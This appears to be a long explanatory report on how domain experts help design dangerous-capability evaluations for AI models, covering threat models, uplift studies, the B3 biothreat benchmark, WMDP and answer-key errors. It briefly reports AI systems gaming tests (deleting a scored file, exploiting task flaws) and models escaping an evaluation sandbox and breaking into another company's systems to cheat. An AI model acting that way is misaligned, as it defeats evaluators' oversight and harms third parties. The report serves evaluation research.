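# The role of domain experts in designing dangerous-capability evaluations

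## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and who builds them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. Developers of the most capable models test mostly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for sophisticated cyberattacks, and for AI research without human direction, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that evaluators use to score and compare models. In other tests, evaluators have a model work inside a simulated computer network, or have volunteers attempt a technical task with and without a model's help.

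Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines dangerous-capability evaluations as measurements on proxy tasks, from which evaluators infer what a model could do in the real world. The tests almost never reproduce the harm itself. In the paper's example, evaluators cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI, but they can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the subject. How much a proxy task reveals about the real danger depends on facts about virology, network defence or criminal behaviour that most machine-learning researchers have had no reason to learn. This is why evaluators are interested in domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the field of harm, such as virologists, clinicians, lawyers and penetration testers (who break into computer systems with their owners' permission).

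### The decisions and the people who inform them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations when deciding whether to release a model. Several developers have made if-then commitments. For instance, if testing shows that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. The level of ability that triggers such a commitment is called a capability threshold. Companies' planned responses to crossing a threshold vary widely. In the policies that the report compares, Meta would not release a model it rated as high risk, while Microsoft would review it further and add mitigations.

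An inconclusive result can matter as much as a clear one. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. If a test misses a dangerous ability, developers may release a harmful model, but false alarms hold back useful models and lead people to ignore the test.

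AI companies do much of the testing themselves. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, as do independent organisations such as METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and SecureBio, which builds biological tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outsiders running their own evaluations on early versions of a model, reviewing the company's methods, and probing models as subject experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing. The panel scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

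OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Developers may also consult experts without having them check the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer a score of 25% for outside validation of its risk models. External experts had joined the developer's threat-modelling exercises, but this did not count as reviewing the final threat models.

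### From a decision to a task

The design of an evaluation ought to begin with the decision that the results will inform, well before anyone writes questions for a model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes this process most explicitly. It works from the decision down to the test, with each choice narrowing the next. In the example used throughout, a decision maker, such as a regulator, wants to know whether an AI system would enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

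The decision is whether to allow the system to be deployed. Gekker and colleagues assume that experts will analyse the results before anyone decides, and that the regulator cares only about the next year and about infrastructure within one jurisdiction. These assumptions reduce the work needed later. For example, a state without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario.

The next step is to define the threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. The regulator might fear any developer anywhere, or only those already employed at the facilities. Gekker and colleagues choose the second group, the insiders. A risk scenario then adds particulars to the threat model, such as a class of target and a time-frame. In an insider scenario, a programmer at a water company might set out to disable its servers within the year.

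The designers derive a critical capability from the scenario, meaning the ability that would make the decisive difference to this attacker. It may be a bottleneck, the hardest part of the work, or whatever allows an attack to scale up. The insider can already program and knows the facility, so help with either changes little. The insider also starts within the network and so doesn't need to research the target from outside. Gekker and colleagues select the ability the insider lacks, which is to move from one machine to other, more important ones while still being able to run malicious code. Security practitioners call this movement between machines lateral movement. Their working threshold is code that achieves lateral movement and causes damage in 10% of attempts, and they want experts to settle any such figure before there are any scores.

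The earlier choices determine most of the task. A suitable task would start the model on an ordinary employee's machine in a simulated network and give it what an employee would know. Security products that meet the state's certification rules would guard the other machines, and evaluators would repeat the attempt often enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from zero. An attack on the same facility by an outsider would need a different test, and a model might pass one and fail the other. Existing material seldom fits a scenario this closely. Gekker and colleagues point out that some puzzles evaluators borrow from security competitions have little to do with security.

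All this is practitioners' advice. Gekker and colleagues report no experiment in which evaluations designed this way predicted harm better than others, and they leave such validation to future work. The choice of capability is probably the weakest step. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts can misidentify the bottleneck. A model that fails at the chosen skill may also still help an attacker in an untested way. The insider, for example, might get around the problem through colleagues rather than code. The work also requires what the Google DeepMind paper calls "an enormous amount of threat modeling", and Gekker and colleagues accept that designers can rarely list every threat in advance and will have to revise as they go.

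### Capability, safeguards and uplift

The insider case could lead to quite different studies, and many results are misread because people confuse one kind with another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, an overview from August 2026, sorts biological evaluations by what they test and what their findings can establish. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) convenes the working group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation. The group's members come from bodies that evaluate models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

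A capability evaluation measures how a model, or a system built around it, performs on specified tasks, such as operating in a simulated network. A high score is evidence of ability if the model achieved it without cheating. A low score is much weaker evidence, because it helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the evaluators elicited the system's full performance. Scores from different generations of models are comparable only if the systems and procedures match. Even running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can change its score, and evaluators do not always report which setting they used.

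A safeguard evaluation tests whether specified controls stop an AI system from giving harmful help. Here the evaluator would check whether the product as sold, with its filters and monitoring switched on, gives the insider the code. A good result shows that those controls worked in that configuration. It is not evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability, so someone who gets around the filters might still obtain the code.

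An uplift study measures how much more people can achieve with an AI model than without it, where "without" normally still allows ordinary tools such as internet search. For example, researchers would randomly assign some developers to work with the model and others to work without it, then compare how far each group got. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that randomising matters because neither benchmarks nor red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, can support causal claims about human performance. The result still depends on who took part, what they attempted, what else they could use, and whether the study had enough participants to detect an effect large enough to matter.

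*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes contrasting results. By 2025, frontier models had beaten experts' scores on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, but a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task.

The NTI overview states that none of these studies measures biological risk directly. To estimate risk from a score, an analyst needs a threat model and evidence that the ability eases a bottleneck on the path to harm or makes the harm worse. A higher score on a knowledge test may mean little if the attacker still has no materials, hands-on skill or laboratory. Help with a failing experiment would matter more if it got someone through a step they could not otherwise complete. The risk therefore depends on the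 actor, since a model that hardly helps a novice can greatly help a well-equipped laboratory.

### What a score means

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Gekker and colleagues retell a case in which it failed. An AI system had to debug a program and was scored on whether its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file and produced no output, which earned it a nearly perfect score.

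Most failures are less obvious, and test builders often do not look for them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample covers benchmarks of every sort, so the figures describe the field in general, not dangerous-capability evaluations in particular. Domain experts are well placed to judge two of the components of validity that the paper lists: content validity, or whether the tasks cover everything important about the ability, and ecological validity, or whether the tasks resemble the real setting.

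Interpreting a score also requires a comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the score that people of stated skill reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. In the review, 32.4% of the benchmarks had a human comparison. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, criticise model reports that may place a model "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for the same reason that human baselines need more rigour and transparency. A virologist with one hour and no internet would set a different baseline from one with a day, a library and a bonus for right answers, and a model's score could fall between the two.

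### What "domain expert" covers

The term "domain expert" covers several kinds of knowledge that one person seldom has. In discussions of biological risk, it usually refers to someone with laboratory skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. Someone who has it can recognise when a plausible written answer would not rescue a failed experiment.

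Knowledge of how attackers behave is a separate kind of expertise. In the insider example, it justified leaving outside research off the list. One design principle of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, is that threat models should draw on the record of past bioterrorist attempts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses assumptions about the attacker to set the test conditions. Evaluators work as hard to draw out the model's abilities as an attacker of the assumed sophistication would, and they supply what the attacker already knows as hints. For an organised group, they run many sessions and divide the labour among participants.

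Professional practice is knowledge of how a trade runs from day to day, such as which security products a utility installs or what a hospital laboratory would notice. Legal knowledge covers what evaluators may test, what they may share and what they must do. It shapes tasks before anyone writes them, because fully testing a weapons or cyber risk can exceed legal and safety limits, and evaluators then use proxies.

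An eminent expert in one of these areas can be a layman in another. When a microbiologist rates how much a model would help a novice, as OpenAI's panel did, the rating requires judgements about both microbes and novices, and a career in the laboratory prepares a person much better to judge the microbes.

### What machine-learning researchers bring

Virologists and lawyers aren't trained to find out what a model can do at its best. Machine-learning researchers call this elicitation, and it can change an evaluation's result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for trying out multi-step attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising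 at the largest budget. Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the chance to retry. An expert typing questions into a chat window would see little of these effects.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, OpenAI adversarially retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for this kind of elicitation, so OpenAI asked external assessors to review its methods rather than repeat the work. It revised the final procedure in response to their comments.

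Automation lets evaluators rerun a test on each new version of a model and grade far more answers than a panel of specialists could read. It can also introduce errors that people have to catch. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some of the tests by exploiting flaws in them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

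Ten straight failures are weak evidence that a model is below the 10% threshold in the insider example. A model exactly at that threshold would still have about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of failing ten independent attempts in a row. Evaluators would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

Containing a capable model during an evaluation is a problem for security practitioners as much as for machine-learning researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

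The balance between the two groups shifts from one part of an evaluation to the next. Three questions apply to each part: what do domain experts change, what went wrong where they were absent, and what goes wrong even where they took part? A threat model depends on who chose the attacker and on what evidence. Tasks and answer keys (the answers a benchmark treats as correct) depend on whether a specialist would accept the questions as realistic and the answers as right. A baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Scoring depends on whether graders agree with one another, and whether a model that grades in their place agrees with them. An uplift study depends on how closely its participants resemble the people in the threat model, and a threshold depends on who decided that a given score was dangerous. Finally, the law may have kept evaluators from testing or publishing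 something needed for the decision.

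## Choosing the attacker and the route to harm

A threat model for biological weapons can describe the attacker in some detail. McCaslin and colleagues offer developers sample wording in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. They assume that specialised laboratory techniques would defeat many such groups, so an AI model would be worrying if it gave doctoral-level advice on those techniques in a form that novices could follow. Testing for such advice would reveal little about how much the model could help a state weapons programme, which already employs people with these skills.

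A developer can name an attacker in its framework but leave that attacker out of its tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a capability threshold from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for models that could help "an individual with only introductory biology experience" develop a biological weapon. The threshold also covers help with designing far more damaging weapons, but G42 does not name an attacker for that case. Its preliminary tests measure models' accuracy on public biology benchmarks and involve no beginners. Only the laboratory studies with human participants, which G42 lists as a more ambitious option, could include them.

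*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that evaluators describe every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each attribute has tiers, which the author, James Zhang, took from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Evaluators would fix the profile before testing, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. This would prevent a developer from deciding which attacker the scores apply to after seeing them. Zhang does not report any tests of the taxonomy.

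The attacker of concern also changes as models improve. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could assist "moderately-resourced state programs". Some tests still focus on novices, though. The developer of a model called Beam recently asked 20 participants to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, to see whether Beam helped novices more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial involved no laboratory work and therefore could not capture tacit knowledge.

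The choice of weapon also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which 527 teams played attackers. Overall, the help that models gave fell below the study's threshold of concern. Help with radiological weapons was slightly above the threshold, and biological weapons raised the least concern. A developer who tested only biological weapons would have missed the only result above the threshold.

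### What earlier question sets left out

The most detailed attempt to connect a threat model to a test is the framework for writing biological questions in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025). Gary Ackerman has published on bioterrorism since at least 2004. He and his colleagues object to earlier question sets on three grounds, all of which come from thinking about attackers first and biology second.

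One objection is that question writers have tried to cover as many topics as possible, and an overall percentage does not show which questions a model got right. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions on tacit knowledge, but whose correct answers to the other 25% together give fairly comprehensive instructions for one weapons-related task. Guessing would also score 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a reader of the score would probably conclude that the model knew nothing, even though it could give an attacker most of the help he wanted with that task.

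In a second example, two models take a test of 100 questions, sorted into ten groups of ten. One model answers four questions correctly in every group, for a total of 40. The other answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest, for a total of 50. If the five groups it fails are the ones that measure potential damage and uplift, the first model might be more dangerous despite its lower total. Scattered questions can also exaggerate progress, since ten or twenty of them may depend on a single underlying ability, and one improvement could then add ten or twenty points to the score.

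Both examples are hypothetical, and Ackerman and colleagues do not identify a real model with either pattern. Still, the examples show that a total score is uninformative unless someone knows how the questions are related.

Attackers also differ in skill, and Ackerman and colleagues think that benchmarks such as WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, focus on sophisticated attackers. A state might ask a model about new techniques for modifying an organism or about industrial-scale production. A small extremist cell would choose a simpler agent and ask more basic questions. Low-skilled attackers deserve attention because they are more likely to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm. However, including them makes the test harder to interpret because their questions may be identical to those of a harmless beginner.

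This objection applies more to question sets than to studies with volunteers. OpenAI's 2024 study, *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation*, recruited 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. It randomised the two groups separately, so it could estimate the effect of GPT-4 on each.

The remaining objection is that much of an attack lies outside biology. Attackers must pick a target, avoid the authorities and perhaps manipulate public reaction. These choices interact with the technical ones, since the choice of pathogen, for example, may limit the choice of target. Ackerman and colleagues also want evaluations to cover the decision whether to attempt an attack at all, because access to a capable model could make someone more confident of success and so more willing to try. A virologist asked to write hard virology questions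 would have little reason to include these topics.

### From activities to prompts

The framework replaces the flat list of questions with five levels. The top level consists of categories, the broad domains of activity in an attack, such as acquisition. Each category contains elements, and finding people to do the work is an element of acquisition. Each element contains tasks, the specific activities that contribute to it, such as choosing how to meet staffing needs. Each task contains queries, the questions an attacker might ask to complete it. A prompt is the exact text that an evaluator gives the model to get a query answered, and one query may need several prompts. Evaluators can trace any answer back to the activity it would serve, or add up results at any level.

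Ackerman and colleagues drafted the categories and elements for bacterial weapons from the literature and their own experience, and ten biosecurity experts then corrected the draft. Between them, the experts had worked at places such as the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the US National Intelligence Council and university medical departments. The resulting schema has nine categories and 27 elements. The team avoided the usual term "biothreat chain" because the steps branch and loop back. An attacker may therefore be able to go around a step that a model can't help with, whereas in a chain the model's failure at that step would protect against the whole attack.

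The same ten experts listed 117 tasks. They marked each as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or a mixture. They also noted whether it applied to every attack or only to certain agents, objectives or pathways, and estimated how much a language model could help. Fifteen people then wrote the queries. Seven were experts, and eight were graduate students or similar people with little or no technical background in biology, whose job was to ask what a less skilled attacker would ask. At least three people, including an expert, worked on each task, and five worked on the tasks where the experts expected AI to matter most.

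The writers produced 2,991 queries. The team removed those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and was left with 1,361. About 29% of these belong to four categories concerned mainly with decisions, deception and secrecy: whether to use a biological weapon, whom to attack, how to amplify the effect, and how to avoid detection. Experts on terrorism changed the test's content most visibly in these categories.

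They changed it less than the objection about non-biological steps would suggest. The team set aside queries that apply to terrorism in general, such as those on covert communication, because it wanted to measure biological risk specifically. It saved those queries for possible use in other benchmarks. A real attacker would still need that general help, and a model that gave it freely would score no worse on this benchmark.

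The stand-ins for unskilled attackers are also imperfect. Ackerman and colleagues describe them as people without significant expertise in biological weapons or terrorism, but of the three whose backgrounds they list, one was a doctoral candidate in criminology and terrorism and another was a master's student in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. These two had probably read more about attacks than most would-be attackers, though they might not have known much microbiology.

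### Keeping the questions that a search engine cannot answer

The team next had to turn queries into prompts and decide which to keep. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (2025), Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues describe collecting over 7,000 candidates from people writing prompts through a web-based process, a red-teaming exercise, and existing benchmarks. They planned for red-teaming participants of differing ability to play various attackers in immersive scenarios, which might produce prompts that nobody would think of while working down a list of tasks. After removing duplicates, testing the remaining prompts and checking their quality, the team had 1,010 prompts, which make up the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3).

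The main test was for what Ackerman and colleagues call uplift diagnosticity. A prompt is diagnostic if a good answer would be evidence that the model gives an attacker something he could not easily get elsewhere. A great deal of information about biological weapons is already public, so a model that repeats it accurately may change nothing. The team therefore tried the prompts on conventional search tools, without a language model, and kept those that the tools could not easily answer. A prompt could qualify for any of four reasons:

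- The information was possibly not on the web.
- The question needed analysis beyond simple searches.
- Finding everything would have taken a long time, possibly several hours.
- The search produced an inaccurate answer.

This filter sensibly discards questions that a subject expert might keep simply because they are difficult. Its results depend on the searcher, who might need ten minutes or several hours to find the same answer. They also go out of date quickly, because a prompt stops being diagnostic once someone publishes a clear answer. Conventional search is becoming outdated as a comparison too, since attackers can now turn to other AI models. Beam's developer therefore used Kimi K3 as its comparison, to find out what releasing one more model would add.

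B3 also names real biological-weapons agents, whereas many benchmark builders substitute less dangerous organisms to avoid spreading hazardous information. Ackerman and colleagues object that a model may have learned about the real agent and its substitute from very different material. The public literature contains less laboratory detail on a tightly controlled pathogen but may contain a long history of its use as a weapon. A model's score on the substitute could therefore overstate or understate its ability with the real agent. They consider the real names acceptable partly because B3 has no answer key that an attacker could steal.

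### The pilot

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (2025), by Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, tests the B3 benchmark on one open-source model comparable to leading proprietary ones. The team withheld the model's name because it refused so few prompts that naming it might help an attacker. It refused about 8.1% of them, but ordinary users might see more refusals, because the team deliberately worked around its safeguards to get more answers to study. After the team discarded a few nonsensical answers, including some about Brussels sprouts that resulted from misreading the name of a bacterium, 942 remained.

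Fifteen experts rated the answers. Some had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a related science, some knew biodefence, and others knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. Each expert read about 200 to 400 answers and scored them from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard, and from 0 to 5 for novelty. They also rated how likely a user would be to accept each answer. The team set two thresholds on the ten-point scales, 6 for a cautious reader and 8 for one who tolerates more risk.

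| Measure | Answers at or above the cautious threshold | Answers at or above the tolerant threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Hazardous, or both accurate and complete | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Hazardous, accurate and complete | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Weighted risk score | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The weighted score combines hazard with accuracy and completeness. It rises for novel answers and falls for refusals and for answers that a user would probably reject. The paper's printed formula multiplies the hazard part by the accuracy-and-completeness part, which would give a typical answer a score in the hundreds. Adding the two parts fits the reported average of about 33 and the thresholds of 55 and 70 much better, so anyone reusing the formula should check it first.

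Ackerman and colleagues averaged the grades for the last three rows. On a scale where A is safest, they gave the model B+ by the cautious standard and A- by the tolerant one. The grade depends heavily on how they combined the ratings. Nearly half the answers cross the cautious threshold if they can qualify on hazard alone or on accuracy and completeness together, but only a tenth do if they must qualify on all three.

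The difference between those figures implies that about 30% of the answers were accurate and complete, and responded to prompts that a search engine could not easily answer, yet the experts did not rate them as hazardous. Most of those answers may really be harmless. But the experts judged each answer separately, so they had no way to notice a danger that arises only from how answers fit together, as it does with the imagined model that scored 25%.

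The published results don't settle the question, because they cover only the nine categories and don't show whether the model covered any of the 117 tasks from end to end. They also don't separate attackers by skill, so an answer gets the same score whether a beginner or a trained microbiologist would be using it. The model performed about equally well in all nine categories, and the team concluded that the model's developer should strengthen safeguards in all of them. The pilot shows that experts can carry out the procedure, but the team did not run an older question set on the same model, so the pilot can't show that the expert-built structure leads to a different verdict.

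Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026), in *BioVeil MATRIX*, also criticise the framework. They find it too focused on tasks and say that it doesn't cover the whole life cycle of misuse or include a scale for how far a model escalates. The life-cycle criticism is hard to reconcile with the framework's schema, which runs from the decision to attack through to delivery. The criticism about escalation has more force. Their own scale runs from refusal, through general discussion and abstract steps, to help that resembles a working procedure, and it would record a kind of difference that B3's ratings capture only indirectly. They also specify their attacker as someone with limited biology training and no access to a laboratory.

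### Scenarios drafted from policy documents

A team can also choose its routes to harm without studying attackers much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the eight risk categories in *DRYLAB-Bench*, such as drug resistance, from official documents, including the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, two US executive orders and the EU's AI Act. In each scenario, an AI agent is given a protein and must propose single mutations that would make the protein more dangerous in a specified way.

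Two computational biologists led the drafting of the scenarios, with help from language models. It is unclear how much the models helped. The main text describes them as purely assistive tools, but according to a figure caption, they generated the candidate scenarios from policy reports and human-written templates. The team then kept a scenario only if published laboratory experiments had already measured the effects of the relevant mutations. Thirty scenarios remained after another computational biologist, who had not drafted them, checked that the biology was sound and the numbering consistent.

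This approach allows scoring without a panel of experts or a new experiment. Wang and colleagues look up each proposed mutation among 187,695 existing measurements. They tested 15 models. Without tools, 21.4% of the proposals were among the most dangerous tenth of measured mutations, over twice the share expected from random choice. With six specialist biological tools and several rounds of revision, the share was 23.5%. The team could not cleanly separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra rounds because its control runs were too noisy. It also ran the models at low reasoning effort, which may understate what they can do.

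The measurements concern single mutations, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about how a modified organism would behave. Their experts in computational biology, virology and genetics could judge whether a scenario made biological sense, but the paper does not describe anyone asking whether an attacker would want the result or be able to use it. The requirement for existing data also shaped the coverage. Drug resistance has six scenarios, while agriculture and ecology together have one, which may reflect what laboratories have measured more than what is dangerous.

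Ackerman and colleagues' reasoning implies that a small cell would choose an unsophisticated agent and have little use for a redesigned protein. DRYLAB-Bench is therefore mainly evidence about states and well-equipped laboratories, though the paper does not present it that way. However, experts in specialist biological tools built it to test language models working with those tools, a route that B3's experts on attackers had postponed.

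### Attacks that nobody has tried

Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody involved in building such benchmarks has developed, planned or carried out a biological attack, for a state or anyone else. Whichever consultants they choose, benchmark builders therefore have to reason from past cases and by deduction. Ackerman and colleagues cite Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart's argument that an evaluation works only if evaluators are at least as good as attackers at finding harmful uses, and they accept that attackers may have stronger motives to look.

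Their defence is that their experts have assessed real threats for governments or studied past cases closely, and so probably know more about biological weapons than most attackers do. This is persuasive for obstacles that every group faces, such as obtaining materials, finding people it can trust and avoiding attention. Someone who has studied earlier plots will know where such groups got stuck, whereas a machine-learning researcher writing questions from a textbook would not.

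The argument is less persuasive for routes that new technology opens up. The team asked its experts for tasks that would remain valid for at least five years and would not change with every slightly new technology. This instruction keeps the benchmark from ageing quickly but also steers the experts away from whatever is new. Ackerman and colleagues reply that the structure is easy to revise, since a new pathway would affect only the tasks and elements connected with it, but someone must still notice the pathway first.

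Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. Zhang points out that its standard catalogues of attackers' methods, such as MITRE ATT&CK, describe behaviour that defenders have already observed. Profiling attackers by their attributes partly avoids this dependence on past observations, because an evaluator can imagine a well-funded, patient group that has never existed. But a profile doesn't specify what the group would do. *ABC-Bench* recommends drawing threat models from future capabilities as well as past attempts. In practice, this means consulting both people who build biological tools and people who study terrorists.

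The pilot offers little reassurance about new routes to harm. Its experts rated the novelty of the model's answers at an average of 1.62 out of 5, where 1 means an exact repetition of existing ideas and 2 means slightly novel. But the model was answering questions the team had already thought to ask, so the rating is weak evidence of what it would propose if someone gave it a goal and let it choose the method. Ackerman and colleagues recommend using benchmarks together with red-teaming, in which participants can pursue ideas missing from the schema. Those participants would still be role-playing, for a limited time and without an attacker's motives.

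## Writing biology questions and checking the answers

Once a team has a threat model, people have to write the questions and decide which answers count as correct. For a multiple-choice test, a writer drafts the question, the right option and several wrong ones, often with a short explanation. Reviewers check the draft, and a program later compares each model's choices with the answer key. The program can't detect errors in the key, so if reviewers miss one, it marks correct answers as wrong.

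Mistakes can enter at any stage. A writer may leave out a condition that the answer depends on, or treat a contested finding as settled. Someone copying a question from a textbook may omit an option or record the wrong letter as the answer. Reviewers may miss these mistakes because they are short of time, or because they read the answer key first and find it plausible.

### MMLU's virology questions

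MMLU is a general-knowledge benchmark from 2021 that covers 57 subjects, including law, chemistry and virology. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered its questions from free online sources, and most of the virology questions came from the textbook *Human Virology*. Researchers used the benchmark for years before anyone checked its answers systematically.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 people check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, or 5,700 in all. The checkers first asked whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they asked whether exactly one option was correct and whether the answer key matched it. They also looked up the original source where they could find it.

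In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had some kind of error, most often a wrong answer key. The paper's chart shows wrong keys in 33% of the questions, unclear questions in 14% and more than one correct answer in 4%, while its text gives 30% for wrong keys and 15% for unclear questions. The other flawed questions had muddled options or no correct option. Errors were much more common in virology than in MMLU as a whole, where Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of questions contain errors.

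Many of the questions with wrong answer keys were easy, such as recognising the description of a pandemic, so the answers were probably scrambled when someone extracted them from the textbook. One key listed sending the American army to West Africa as the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. A virologist reading the set would have noticed many of these errors, as would a careful student with the textbook open.

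The errors made models' knowledge look much weaker than it was. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on the virology questions as published, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors.

The rankings also changed, though this finding is weaker than it looks. Gema and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first, but the original ranking covered dozens of models and the new one only ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 sound questions remained, so a single answer separated the models in first place from those in fifth.

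### How wrong keys hide an ability

Errors in an answer key can keep a capable model from triggering safeguards. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions, the key is wrong on 20 of them, and a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model scores 85. A model that knows every answer will score about 80, because its correct answers to those 20 questions will be marked wrong. Later models won't reach 85 through knowledge alone, however capable they become.

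The more a model knows, the more the faulty keys lower its score. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is 25 + 75*k* on a test with no errors and 25 + 55*k* on this one. A model that knows nothing scores 25 on both. The faulty keys lower the score by 8 points at *k* = 0.4 and by 20 at *k* = 1. The scores of the most knowledgeable models, which matter most for a safety decision, are therefore the least accurate. Evaluators may also see successive models level off at 80 and conclude that progress has stopped.

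A model could score above 80 on this test if it had memorised the faulty answer key. Gema and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones.

### WMDP and its two expert checkers

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that could contribute to weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology. The conference version, also from 2024, has 3,668. The project cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question.

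Academics and technical consultants in each field wrote the questions, and five of the paper's authors worked at SecureBio. The question writers started from threat models. For biology, they followed the development of a weapon from idea through design, construction and testing, and consulted outside biosecurity experts on which areas a public test could safely cover. At least two experts from different organisations then checked every question for quality.

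The writers also had to avoid publishing a guide for attackers, so they asked about knowledge that comes before, is close to, or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, but not about the dangerous knowledge itself. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Two open models achieved similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, a technique for removing hazardous knowledge. This is some evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, though two models are a small sample.

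Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. Their conclusion about low scores depends on the answer keys being accurate and the questions covering what an attacker would ask. Ackerman and colleagues dispute that the questions cover this.

Li and colleagues also used MMLU's virology questions to test whether unlearning had spared harmless knowledge, and the models' scores fell sharply. Gema and colleagues later found errors in more than half of the virology questions they sampled, so it is hard to know how much ordinary virology the models had lost.

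### Expert authors are not enough

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it, and both had worked on WMDP. HLE measures general academic ability, but its biology and chemistry questions show how often experts get their own answer keys wrong.

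For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each proposed question on leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models did badly. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. These rules helped the organisers find hard questions and get through thousands of submissions, but together they favour questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard, and reviewers may not check the key.

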